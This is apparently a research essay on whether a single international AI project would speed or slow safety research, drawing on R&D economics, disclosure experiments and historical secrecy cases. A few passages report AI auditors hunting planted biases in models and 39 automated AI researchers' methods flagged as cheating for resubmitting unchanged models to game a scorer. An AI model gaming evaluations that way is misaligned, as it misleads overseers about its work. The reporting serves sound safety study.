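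A disadvantage of a single project is that it may pursue fewer ideas. Suppose that five companies each try a different approach to a safety problem, that each approach has a 10% chance of success, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. A project that put everything into one approach would need to raise that approach's chance from 10% to 41% to do equally well. This would be difficult even with five times the staff and computing power, because the success rate would have to rise almost in proportion to the resources. If the success rate only doubled, the project would have a 20% chance of success, compared with 41% for the five companies.

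*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), which studied military aircraft development, recommends pursuing several approaches in parallel when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. Much safety research meets these conditions. A first test of a safety method usually costs far less than training a frontier model, and researchers disagree about which methods will work on more capable systems.

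*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) describes an example from Nelson's 1961 article. A prototype fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected total is $90 million and 58 months. With two built in parallel, the air force can choose the better design, and the expected total falls to $88 million and 50.8 months.

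Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one after another. If the air force drops each bad design and tries again, up to three times, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Teams working in sequence can also learn from earlier failures. Parallel work is therefore most valuable when time is short. A project with a secure lead could take the time to try more of its ideas in turn, so it would lose less by having fewer teams.

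Competing companies may also choose less diverse research approaches than the 41% figure assumes. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, show that competitors tend to choose research projects that are too similar. Society benefits when anybody solves a problem and gains little from a second solution of the same kind, but each competitor wants to be the one who solves it. In their model, an unusual approach costs a firm more but makes it less likely that both firms succeed at the same time, which also benefits its rival. The firm bears the whole cost and receives only part of the benefit, so it stays closer to its rival's approach than would be best for society.

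Similar approaches tend to fail together. Suppose all five companies rely on the same assumption about how models learn, and that it has a 20% chance of being right. If it is right, each approach has an independent 50% chance of success, and if it is wrong, they all fail. Each approach still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only 19%, compared with 41% if the approaches were fully independent. A single project would therefore need only a 19% chance of success to match the companies.

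A project could also run several approaches itself. Two independent approaches would match the original 41% if each had a 23% chance of success, and three would do so at 16% each. The American atomic bomb programme did this. According to Scherer, the US authorities initially supported five ways of making the material for the bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four into production. The ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so committing early to the top-ranked method could have failed.

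However, several teams under one management are not necessarily independent. They may share a director, a codebase and a view of which ideas are respectable, and a budget cut could end all the unfashionable approaches at once. But they can tell one another what failed, which companies often keep to themselves. The project would get the most from its teams if they shared results but had separate budgets and leaders with different views. A minimum research budget like the one Petropoulos and colleagues propose would not by itself keep the approaches diverse.

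Countries could collaborate on safety research without forming a joint monopoly on building AI. Rendall and colleagues think that a monopoly would face many of the obstacles that have long hindered international control of atomic energy. They argue that collaboration on safety might succeed even if plans for a monopoly failed, and would make it more likely that whoever first deployed superintelligence knew how to align it. Even a country working alone would have reason to share a solution, since no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. Collaborating only on safety would keep several independent groups at work, but it would do much less than a monopoly to slow the race.

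### Slower decisions

MacAskill's main worries about his proposed international project include bureaucracy and poor decisions. Several governments may take longer to agree than one, a common complaint about ITER, the much-delayed international fusion reactor. He fears that the project could fall behind its competitors, or that incompetence could let AI systems escape control. He also expects it to innovate less than regulated private companies would. He still tentatively prefers an international project to the other feasible options.

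Approval delays would slow short experiments proportionally more than long ones. If every experiment needed a week for approval, a safety team running three-week experiments one after another would complete 13 a year instead of 17, while a six-month training run would take only about 4% longer. A uniform approval process could therefore slow safety research more than the large training runs that most worry governments. Capability researchers also run many small experiments, so they would be delayed too. The project could help both groups by exempting small experiments and reserving its slowest procedures for the largest training runs.

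### When a single project would help

A last calculation combines the loss of independent approaches with the gain in time. Suppose that five companies each pursue one independent approach to a safety problem, with a 10% chance of success each year, and that models requiring the solution are two years away. The chance that at least one company succeeds in time is 65%. Now suppose that a single project runs three approaches, and its larger resources raise the annual chance of each to 12%. Over the same two years, its chance of success is only 54%.

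If ending competition delayed the dangerous models until four years from now, the project's chance of finishing the research in time would rise to 78%. Its chance would equal the companies' if it had about two years and nine months. In this example, the project does safety research more slowly than the companies would, but with a long enough delay it would be more likely to finish before anyone needs the result.

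The answer depends heavily on how independent the companies are. If their five approaches were similar enough to be worth only two independent ones, the companies' chance would fall to 34%, and the project would match it in a little over a year. It could then build dangerous models earlier than the companies and still be as likely to have the solution ready. Someone who thinks today's developers all make the same mistakes should therefore expect much more from a well-run project than someone who thinks they are exploring different ideas.

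The time available for safety research depends mostly on who joins the project and how the leaders use their lead. A project that included both the United States and China, ran several safety teams and held back its own largest training runs would probably improve the chances of solving safety problems in time. A Western project that concentrated on one approach and provoked China into moving faster would reduce those chances, because it would have fewer ideas to test and less time to test them.

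## Controlled experiments on disclosure and access to models

The loss from merging teams into a single project depends partly on how many independent approaches remain once researchers share their results. Experimenters can measure this by giving similar groups the same problem under different disclosure rules. They can also vary how deeply investigators may examine a model, or compare AI researchers with human ones. Few such experiments exist, and they use small tasks that take days or weeks at most.

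### A programming contest under three disclosure rules

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, ran a two-week contest on TopCoder, an online platform for programming competitions. The 733 people who signed up came from 69 countries, and 44% were professionals. Harvard Medical School supplied the problem, which was to write a program that identifies the gene segments making up each of 100,000 genetic sequences as accurately and quickly as possible. A computer scored every submission, so participants could try an idea, see its score and improve it.

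The experimenters randomly divided the participants into three groups of 244 or 245 with similar skill ratings. In the first group, participants could see one another's scores, but not one another's code until the contest ended. In the second, everyone could read every program as soon as it was submitted. The third group followed the first rule for one week and the second for the other. Each group competed for $1,000 a week. When code was disclosed immediately, half of this money went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

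| Result | Disclosure at the end | Disclosure from the second week | Immediate disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score needed to reach the top tenth | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Immediate disclosure reduced participation and effort. Active participants reported working 10.0 hours on average, compared with 14.1 hours under late disclosure, though only 60% answered the survey. Based on the paper's totals, they also made 3.0 submissions each, compared with 6.9 under late disclosure (the paper gives the first figure as 3.9, which does not match those totals). Boudreau and Lakhani expected this, because people have less reason to work hard on something a competitor can copy. But some of the drop may have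 been work that participants no longer needed to do. Of the 33 active participants, 30 read other people's programs, about 34 each, and may have learned from them what they would otherwise have had to test.

The best programs were much better under immediate disclosure, since participants could build on whichever solution was ahead. These participants also tried 30% fewer approaches, partly because they submitted less. They made about five submissions for each approach, compared with about twelve in the late-disclosure group. But their submissions were also more concentrated on a few approaches. By a standard measure of concentration, their submissions were as varied as an even spread over seven approaches, compared with ten for the late-disclosure group.

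Losing some variety did little harm in this problem because participants could quickly see from the scores which approaches worked. Safety researchers often have no such score. If they all adopt the approach that looks best early on, they may not find out for years that it fails on more capable models. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that immediate disclosure could lock people into a poor approach, and they do not expect it to produce higher quality in every setting.

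The contest is also weak statistical evidence, because the experimenters ran each rule only once. They describe the difference in participation as significant, but by a simple test on the raw counts, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 11% of the time. The evidence on quality is even weaker, because under immediate disclosure one exceptional programmer could have raised all the top scores by posting a solution that everyone else could copy. The third group's results are somewhat reassuring, since most of them fall between those of the other two.

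The contest also did not test secrecy as a government would practise it. The late-disclosure group had to wait only two weeks, and no reviewer could block a program's release. The contest more closely resembles a decision within an international project about whether its safety teams should share unfinished work. The third group's results suggest a compromise in which teams work separately at first and then pool what they have. That group had nearly as many participants and approaches as the late-disclosure group and achieved a better top score. A project could easily try this, although a single contest is weak evidence for it.

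The contest also shows that outsiders can contribute. Harvard Magazine reports that the programmers had no known experience with biology, yet their best programs were faster and more accurate than a publicly available benchmark. The organisers could use outsiders because the whole problem could be described in public and the answers scored automatically. A closed project could do the same with any safety problem that it can separate from its secret models.

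### Finding planted faults with different kinds of access

MacAskill's treaty would generally limit outsiders to querying the project's models. How much this would matter depends on how many faults researchers can find through queries alone. To measure this, experimenters train a fault into a model and have an investigator look for it. An investigator with black-box tools can only send prompts and read the answers, while one with white-box tools can also examine or alter the model's internals.

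In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor looked for biases about race, gender or age that the experimenters had planted in models for clinical use. The auditor had 15 turns and could write up to 40,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Each request to a white-box tool used two turns. The auditor found racial bias most easily and age bias least easily.

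Its success with black-box tools correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model stated its bias. Query access is therefore most useful for finding faults that show up in what a model writes. If experimenters test auditors only on models that often state their faults, they will overestimate what outsiders can discover by asking questions. For models that rarely do, a project might have to grant deeper access, provided that white-box tools can find what questioning misses, which this correlation does not establish.

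The paper also argues that experimenters should test white-box tools together with black-box ones, because anyone who can see inside a model can almost certainly query it too. The relevant measure for an access policy is how many additional faults investigators find when they have both kinds of tool.

Measuring the value of access takes many repetitions. *AuditBench* (2026) ran an investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 sixteen times for every combination of target model and tools. Even this leaves considerable uncertainty about any one model. If an investigator finds the fault in 8 of 16 runs, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points. Two sets of tools would have to differ by about 35 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Averages over many models are more precise, but one audit by one team at each level of access would reveal very little about how much access helps.

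Both experiments used AI systems as investigators, and the experimenters knew the right answer. Someone auditing a real frontier model does not know whether it has a fault, and so cannot tell when to stop looking. Faults that arise by accident may also be harder to recognise than planted ones. No government restricted what the investigators could ask or report, as an international project's security rules might.

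### AI systems as safety researchers

The people running a closed project might hope that AI systems could replace the researchers they exclude. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested such systems on ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.8 model did the research.

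Five copies of Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each copy read a survey of published work, proposed a training method and tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes. An automatic evaluator then calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. It disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities. The copies posted their results in a shared forum and tried again.

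For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea but could not test or revise it. The best AI method overtook the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

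Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison. The AI researchers could learn from every attempt, and luck inflates their result because it is the best of about 150 scored methods. The AI researchers still cost much less per idea. Running five copies for 48 hours cost $960, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips used for training. A human researcher paid $150 an hour would earn up to $1,200 for a single idea.

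The study also includes a small disclosure experiment. The copies closed 23.3% of the gap on sycophancy when they could see one another's results and 17.1% when they could not. As in the programming contest, the top result was better with sharing. But the experiment compared only one run of each kind, and repeated runs under the same conditions differed by more than these two did.

Running more copies of the model added few independent ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In another test, Chen and colleagues gave each of five copies a different human idea for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. The variety of the proposals fell from the equivalent of 3.7 equally used families of methods at first to about 1.3 in the second half of the runs, and the final scores were no better than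 without the human ideas. Agreement may be sensible when an approach keeps improving the score, but a project that counted five copies of one model as five independent teams would greatly overestimate its chance of solving a problem on which the favoured approach fails.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on work that no computer could score. The agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about measuring and controlling the personality traits of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate after release. The agents, based on Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use and rented chips to answer each question, and the original authors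 graded the results.

The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. But they gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests, and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human authors later criticised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again with a better idea. A repeat of the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

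Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own answers. Some of the study's core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and the team published the reviews so that others could check its judgement. The original authors had worked on their papers for months, but Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped the agents. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

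An independent group could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, the system that mattered most, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research. The group could still use a competitor's model for its second test, with credits from OpenAI, but an exclusive project would leave no competitor's model to use.

### Whether AI labour could replace outside researchers

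The two studies had such different results largely because Chen and colleagues' AI researchers received a reliable score after every attempt. On problems where this is possible, a closed project could probably replace much of outsiders' work. It might do better, since its AI researchers would have access to unreleased models. In a further test by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Training on this data raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

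Strict security need not prevent such work. With a stored survey of published research but no internet connection, the AI researchers closed 29.4% of the gap on sycophancy, compared with 20.7% when they had neither. These are again single runs, but they suggest that AI researchers in a sealed laboratory could work well using stored research.

Someone still has to write that library and design the tests. Chen and colleagues relied mainly on public benchmarks, and they needed several for each fault. When they had AI researchers improve a model's score on only one test of resistance to instructions hidden in its input, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. It closed 2.0% and −11.9% on two similar tests, the negative figure meaning that the model did worse than before training. Benchmarks also need regular revision as models improve, and newly discovered faults have no benchmarks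 yet. A project that excluded outside researchers would begin with a large stock of their tests and ideas, but would have to find its own replacements as these became obsolete. Work by Kirgis and colleagues suggests that AI systems were not yet good at this kind of open-ended task in mid-2026.

Outsiders would be harder to replace as critics. A monitor based on Opus 4.8 checked the AI researchers, which used the same model, and Chen and colleagues classed 39 of 1,601 proposed methods as cheating. Most of these resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a better score by luck. Copies of one model may miss the same mistakes, and the project's managers would decide which of their warnings to act on. A project could reduce the first problem by using models from several developers, if other developers remained.

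Outsiders could use cheap AI labour too. A small university group with permission to retrain a model could run hundreds of safety experiments that it previously lacked the staff for. As AI systems get better at research, a project that refuses to let outsiders retrain its models would lose more and more of the safety research they could do.

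## Natural experiments on secrecy and restricted access

When a government or company suddenly changes its rules on secrecy or access, some researchers have to follow the new rules while others doing similar work do not. If the two groups were following similar trends before the change, the difference that emerges between them afterwards is a reasonable estimate of its effect.

Economists have used such natural experiments to study American patents in the Second World War, European and American science during and after the First, and research using genetically engineered mice in the 1990s. They have to judge research by the patents, papers and citations it produces.

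### Inventions that the US government kept secret

In July 1940 Congress allowed the Patent Office to order an inventor to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm public safety or defence. Inventors received no patent while the order lasted, and from 1941 those who disclosed the invention risked up to two years in prison. They could not appeal, but they could offer the invention to the government and hope for payment later. By mid-June 1945 the office had issued 11,182 orders, roughly one for every 25 applications. Most orders still in force ended on 30 November 1945. Gross (2022) used this episode in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* to study how secrecy affected the inventors and the people who might have built on their work.

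The review procedure favoured secrecy. Staff from four government agencies assessed the applications. Any one agency could obtain a secrecy order, but all four had to agree to cancel it early, which could take two to six months. Paul Stoutenburgh wrote to the head of the government's wartime research office in April 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave orders in force.

An international project could easily create the same bias. If four reviewers can each block publication, and each has an independent 10% chance of objecting to a harmless paper, 34% of harmless papers will stay secret. Under the AI Futures Project's filtered transparency, both governments must approve a report, so there are two reviewers and the figure is 19%.

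Officials picked out the important inventions to keep secret, and later patents cited these more than 1.5 times as often as typical patents from the same field and year. A simple comparison would therefore make secrecy appear to increase an invention's influence. To avoid this problem, Gross compared secret patents filed early in the war, which could stay secret for five years, with those filed shortly before the mass cancellation, measuring each group against other patents from the same field and year. Secrecy delayed the average patent filed in 1940 by two and a half years, but had no clear effect on the timing of those filed in 1945.

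Longer secrecy led to less follow-on work. Among inventors without contracts from the wartime research office, secret patents filed in 1945, which were kept secret for less time, were about 13 percentage points more likely to receive at least one later citation than those filed in 1940, after allowing for the same difference among other patents. Gross found no such pattern for applications that officials had reviewed but not made secret. Longer secrecy did not change how often firms cited their own secret patents, as expected, since they already knew about them.

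Contractors' patents showed no such loss. Contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, so the people most likely to use an invention may have heard about it anyway.

The missing citations were mostly from patents filed three or four years after the secret one, and the gap then faded. Secrecy therefore seems to have delayed a generation of follow-on inventions without causing people to forget the originals. It mainly reduced a patent's chance of receiving one or two citations. Gross could not detect an effect on the chance of receiving many, so secrecy may have affected the most influential inventions least. Patents did not have to list citations until 1947, so citation counts miss some early follow-on work, but Gross obtained similar results by tracking new technical words in patent titles.

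Secrecy orders also influenced what firms worked on after the war. The table compares a firm that had half of its wartime patent applications in a field made secret with a firm that had almost none. It shows the difference in their chances of filing any patent in that field, adjusted for how each had behaved in the early 1930s. The figures are half of Gross's estimates for a firm with all its applications made secret.

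| Type of firm | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | −14 points | −15 points | −12 points |
| No wartime research contract | −20 points | −19 points | −13 points |
| Wartime research contract | +6 points* | +4 points* | +1 point* |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −34 points | −32 points | −20 points |
| 20 or more patents before 1940 | −11 points* | −9 points* | −9 points* |

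*Chance could easily explain this difference.

Small firms moved away from the affected fields much more than large ones. Some small firms may have started to leave before the war, although the evidence is weak. The drop for small firms in 1946–50 would be about 20 points, rather than 34, if measured from the late 1930s.

Firms with no earlier patents in a field also moved away from it. Those with half their applications made secret were about 30 percentage points less likely to file in the field in 1946–50 than those with hardly any made secret. This comparison is less reliable because these firms have no pre-war record in the field.

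Some firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks it more likely that firms changed their research, because the change was largest among small firms, and large firms would be more inclined to replace patents with trade secrets. Firms may also have stayed away after 1945 because changing direction again was expensive, since a company that had dismissed its radio engineers could not restart the work as soon as an order ended.

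Secrecy also kept some products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 word stems from terms that first appeared in wartime patent titles. About 10% of the stems from patents that officials had not reviewed appeared in a typical catalogue. Almost none of the stems from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 catalogues, but by 1949 there was no clear difference between the two groups.

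It is hard to estimate how much invention the United States lost overall, because nobody knows how fast the fields with the most secrecy orders would have grown without them. Those fields were growing quickly both before and after the war, so the total loss may have been small.

### Scientists cut off from foreign research

The First World War divided scientists into an Allied side, led by Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central side, led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott of their former enemies that officially lasted until 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examined what happened to scientists who had relied on research from the other side.

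The dates that Harvard's librarians stamped on incoming journals show how much the First World War slowed the exchange of research between countries. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war, about 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. Organisers excluded Germans from every international conference in 1919 and from about half as late as 1925.

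Scientists' citations to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85%, relative to their citations to research from home. They went on citing enemy papers from before the war as much as ever, which suggests that they had not seen the new papers, rather than that they knew of them and refused to cite them.

To measure the effect on output, Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. They compared fields that had depended on leading research from the enemy side with fields that had depended on leading research from home. For example, 32% of the leading research that American biochemists cited before the war came from the enemy side, compared with 6% for American biologists. Both groups were in the same country during the war, but the biochemists lost access to much more of the research they used.

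After 1914, the biochemists published about 33% fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had kept pace with the biologists'. Italian physicists, who had depended even more on research from the other side, published 55% fewer papers than scientists who had used leading research only from home. Scientists in dependent fields also produced less Nobel-nominated work and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. Their relative output had not recovered by 1930, four years after the boycott ended. This loss lasted longer than the one Gross found in citations to secret patents.

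The very best papers mattered most, since output fell at least twice as much for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of foreign research as for those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. In absolute terms, previously productive scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the rest, but the less productive half lost more in proportion to what they had published before.

The questions the two sides studied also diverged. Compared with the similarity among papers from the same country, the similarity between the two sides' paper titles fell by almost half a standard deviation. This divergence, which might appeal to people who worry that a single AI project would pursue too few approaches, accompanied a fall in output among the scientists who had lost access to the most foreign research.

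War also harmed science in ways unrelated to missing journals, and Iaria and colleagues tested whether several of these explained their results. They collected more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists in the dependent fields had not died at an unusual rate. The main results did not change when they left out chemists, who did the most weapons work, or when they compared only scientists from the same side and field in the same year.

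Scientists who had relied on foreign research from their own side also published less. Their decline was about half as large as that of scientists cut off from enemy research, although it could be due to chance. The difference between the two declines is not statistically significant when the comparison uses the top 1% of papers, so some of the fall may reflect a general breakdown in travel and correspondence. The estimates also do not measure the total loss to science, because they compare one group of scientists with another and average output fell during the war and the boycott.

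### Cheaper access to engineered mice

Researchers can be kept from building on earlier work even when it isn't secret, because they may know all about a tool and still be unable to use it. During the 1990s DuPont controlled patents on two methods of engineering mice for medical research. Cre-lox lets scientists switch a gene on or off in a chosen tissue, and the Onco method makes mice prone to cancer. Academic laboratories needed expensive licences and had to report their progress to DuPont every year. DuPont also claimed royalties on what researchers later developed with the mice.

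In 1998 and 1999 DuPont signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that removed most of these obstacles for non-profit institutions. The Jackson Laboratory, a large supplier of research mice, could then distribute both types under a simple licence. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), a scientist only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee.

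*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared Cre-lox and Onco mice with other engineered mice that had been freely available all along. Scientists who use an engineered mouse normally cite the paper that first described it, so citations show who is using each mouse and for what. The sample had 2,171 of these original papers, 130 of them on Cre-lox or Onco mice.

Citations to the newly accessible mice rose after the agreements. Aghion's lecture slides, *Économie de la science* (2016), give the increase as 30% in one place and about 20% in another. Most of the increase came from newcomers. Yearly citations by senior authors who had never cited a particular mouse rose by 38%, while citations by those who had cited one before rose by 14%, which could be due to chance. The number of papers that brought new subject keywords to a mouse rose by 26%, while the number with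 only familiar keywords did not clearly change.

Citations were 22% higher in the first years after the agreements and 43% higher four to six years after them, so an evaluation that ended after two years would have missed much of the effect. By the later period, established users were also citing the mice more, perhaps because they were interested in the uses newcomers had found.

Easing access had the largest effect where restrictions had been tightest. Citations to papers on Cre-lox mice, which had been much harder to obtain, rose by 47%, compared with 27% for Onco mice, which laboratories had already been sharing informally. The 47% figure is uncertain because the sample includes only 28 Cre-lox papers.

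Murray and colleagues found that scientists did not create fewer new mice once everybody could use them, whereas participants in the programming contest did less work when competitors could copy their code. The agreements covered only internal research at non-profit institutions, so DuPont could still charge companies. Academics also benefit when others use and cite their mice, while contestants who revealed a good program could lose prize money.

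Citations measure how much researchers used a mouse, not whether they learned anything important. Some laboratories may also have switched from the comparison mice to Cre-lox mice, which would make the increase in total research smaller than it looks. Still, the finding fits other work on intellectual property. Iaria and colleagues cite several studies, including Heidi Williams's 2013 study of the human genome, as evidence that intellectual property rights make it more expensive to build on earlier knowledge.

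### Research restricted because it is dangerous

DuPont restricted access to its mice to earn money, and the Allies meant their boycott as a punishment. Governments restrict research on dangerous pathogens because it could accidentally start an epidemic or help a terrorist, and these concerns are much closer to the reason for controlling AI research. The United States has restricted who may do pathogen research, what scientists may publish and which experiments receive public money.

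After somebody posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001, Congress passed laws that year and the next to control access to dangerous pathogens, including anthrax and Ebola. Laboratories had to register, and staff had to pass security checks. Scientists with clearance could still publish their results. Like DuPont's licences, the checks imposed a fixed burden before the first experiment, so they would probably discourage a newcomer with a speculative idea more than an established group.

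In 2011, a dispute arose over publishing research on H5N1 bird flu. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had produced viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. That December, a US advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments.

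The details could also have helped laboratories monitoring wild viruses for dangerous mutations, but officials had no working system for sharing them only with scientists who needed them. In March 2012, after reading revised versions, the board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared in full within a few months. An AI project that planned to withhold parts of its papers would need a similar system for sharing those parts with trusted outsiders, in place before the first dispute arose.

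From October 2014 to December 2017, the US government paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, which give a pathogen new abilities. The pause covered work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to catch. Officials later exempted some of the projects they had stopped, a sign of how hard it was to decide which work the pause should cover. After the pause ended, experts reviewed each risky proposal before the government funded it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy.

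The pauses applied to federal funding, so they did not prohibit privately funded work or research in other countries. A government that restricted AI research only through its grants would have even less influence, because private companies fund most frontier development.

### Whether the restrictions achieved their aim

Gross's study is the only one of the three economic studies that tests whether a security measure worked. He took 1,143 new word stems from wartime patent titles and traced them through other patents and a large collection of digitised books. Words from secret patents were no more common than other new words until 1945, when their use jumped and stayed higher. If the inventions had become widely known during the war, the jump should have come earlier.

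This is good evidence that the orders kept inventions from the public, but weaker evidence that they kept them from foreign governments, because a spy's theft of a radar design would not show up in published books. Officials could cancel an order if they found that the enemy already had similar technology, so they evidently expected some secrets to lose their value.

Defenders of restrictions on dangerous research respond to the evidence on lost output by saying that the restrictions were meant to slow the work. If an experiment could start a pandemic, running fewer such experiments is a benefit. Scher makes a similar argument about AI, expecting a research ban to remove most of the effort on better training methods. It would be a mistake to count the missing papers as a harm of a policy meant to reduce such research.

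The reply works for gain-of-function research, but it does not justify every loss. The wartime secrecy orders were meant to stop foreign powers from using American inventions. The United States still wanted its own firms to invent, so the policy did harm when it led small companies to leave a field. Similarly, a pause on making viruses more contagious achieves nothing useful if it also delays a vaccine. Defenders need to show that the restrictions reduced dangerous work more than protective work.

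It is also hard to learn from the absence of disasters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a type of research has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that restrictions halve it. The chance of ten years passing without a catastrophe would be about 90% without restrictions and 95% with them. Researchers would therefore learn almost nothing from ten such years about whether the restrictions worked, even though halving the risk would be extremely valuable. They could learn more by counting near misses and laboratory accidents, as long as people reported them honestly.

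### What carries over to AI safety research

Restrictions most harmed people who wanted to build on others' work and people not yet established in the field. Small firms left the areas where the government had made their patents secret, and new laboratories began using engineered mice once access was cheap. Their counterparts in AI are university groups, independent evaluators and scientists from other fields. Kokotajlo and Cotra want these same outsiders to examine the leading models.

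The managers of an international project might not notice this harm if they judged their secrecy rules only by their own staff's productivity. Gross found no loss of follow-on work among government contractors, who could share secret inventions with permission. The managers would also need to track outside research, including how many new groups were studying the project's models and whether those groups were asking new questions.

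The case of DuPont's patented mice suggests that outsiders can have useful access to a technology without owning it. DuPont kept its patents while a separate organisation handled requests under standard terms. An AI project could similarly let an independent body arrange access to its models, so that researchers did not have to negotiate with the developer or justify every question. However, a model that left the project's control could quickly help someone build a more dangerous one, a risk the mice did not pose. The project would therefore still have to monitor how people used its models, and would probably need more detailed terms of access.

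Secrecy rules can also require those who want secrecy to justify it. The US law that replaced the wartime system in 1951 limited each order to one year unless an agency asked to renew it, and gave inventors a right of appeal. From 2005 to 2015, the Patent Office issued 1,171 orders for 5.8 million applications, about one in 5,000. Peace explains much of the difference from wartime, but an expiry date does force the agency to reconsider whether an order is still needed. A year may be too long for AI safety research, since a finding about one model can lose much of its value when the developer replaces that model.

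The First World War case is most relevant to a project that excludes a major scientific power. Scientists on both sides lost access to work they needed, and those who had depended on it most were still behind after the boycott ended. If American and Chinese safety researchers stopped reading each other's work, a later agreement between their governments might not quickly restore what they had lost. The finding about the top 1% of papers concerns published research, so it does not show that safety researchers need access to the top 1% of models, though it would be unwise to assume that ordinary models are good enough.

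The main difficulty with these economic studies is that they count patents, papers and citations without separating protective work from dangerous work. In the earlier example, a safety problem needs four years of work, and the models that require the solution are five years away. If secrecy cut the pace of both safety and capability research by a third, the solution would take six years and the models seven and a half, so the margin would grow from 12 months to 18. If it cut the pace of safety research by a third but capability research by only a tenth, the solution would arrive about five months after the models.

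The second outcome is a real possibility for an international project. Its capability researchers would mostly be insiders with permission to share their work, like the wartime contractors. But much of the safety research might depend on outsiders, who would face most of the restrictions. Measures like Kokotajlo's, which give outsiders access to the models but not the training methods, would reduce this imbalance.

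## Secret state programmes: nuclear weapons, fusion and cryptography

Histories of secret state programmes show what secrecy does inside a project, such as whether staff learn of a danger in time. Counts of patents and papers show little of this. Three useful cases are the American atomic bomb programme, research on controlled nuclear fusion, and cryptography.

Each of these programmes is a single case with many causes, and people retell near-disasters more often than rules that worked. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) treats the bomb's history as a source of hints about dangers and strategies, not as a forecast. Five major powers attempted a bomb during the Second World War, which allows some comparison, but their budgets, scientists and fortunes in the war differed too much to isolate the effect of secrecy. The histories are most reliable on who lacked a particular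 fact and what changed once they learned it.

### What the bomb's builders were allowed to know

The Manhattan Project, the main phase of the American programme from 1942, employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bomb. Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium-235, the rare form that a bomb needs, from ordinary uranium. The Army wanted to keep the knowledge held at Los Alamos in one place, so most workers at Oak Ridge did not know what they were making. One chemist there could refer to uranium only as "Tuballoy", under threat of imprisonment, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.’s Interview* (2006).

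The physicist Richard Feynman describes in *Los Alamos From Below* how this division almost caused a disaster. Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring its uranium-235, and Emilio Segrè of Los Alamos insisted on going to see why. The Army at first refused. When Segrè got there, he saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium solution through the plant and learned that they planned to handle the purified material the same way.

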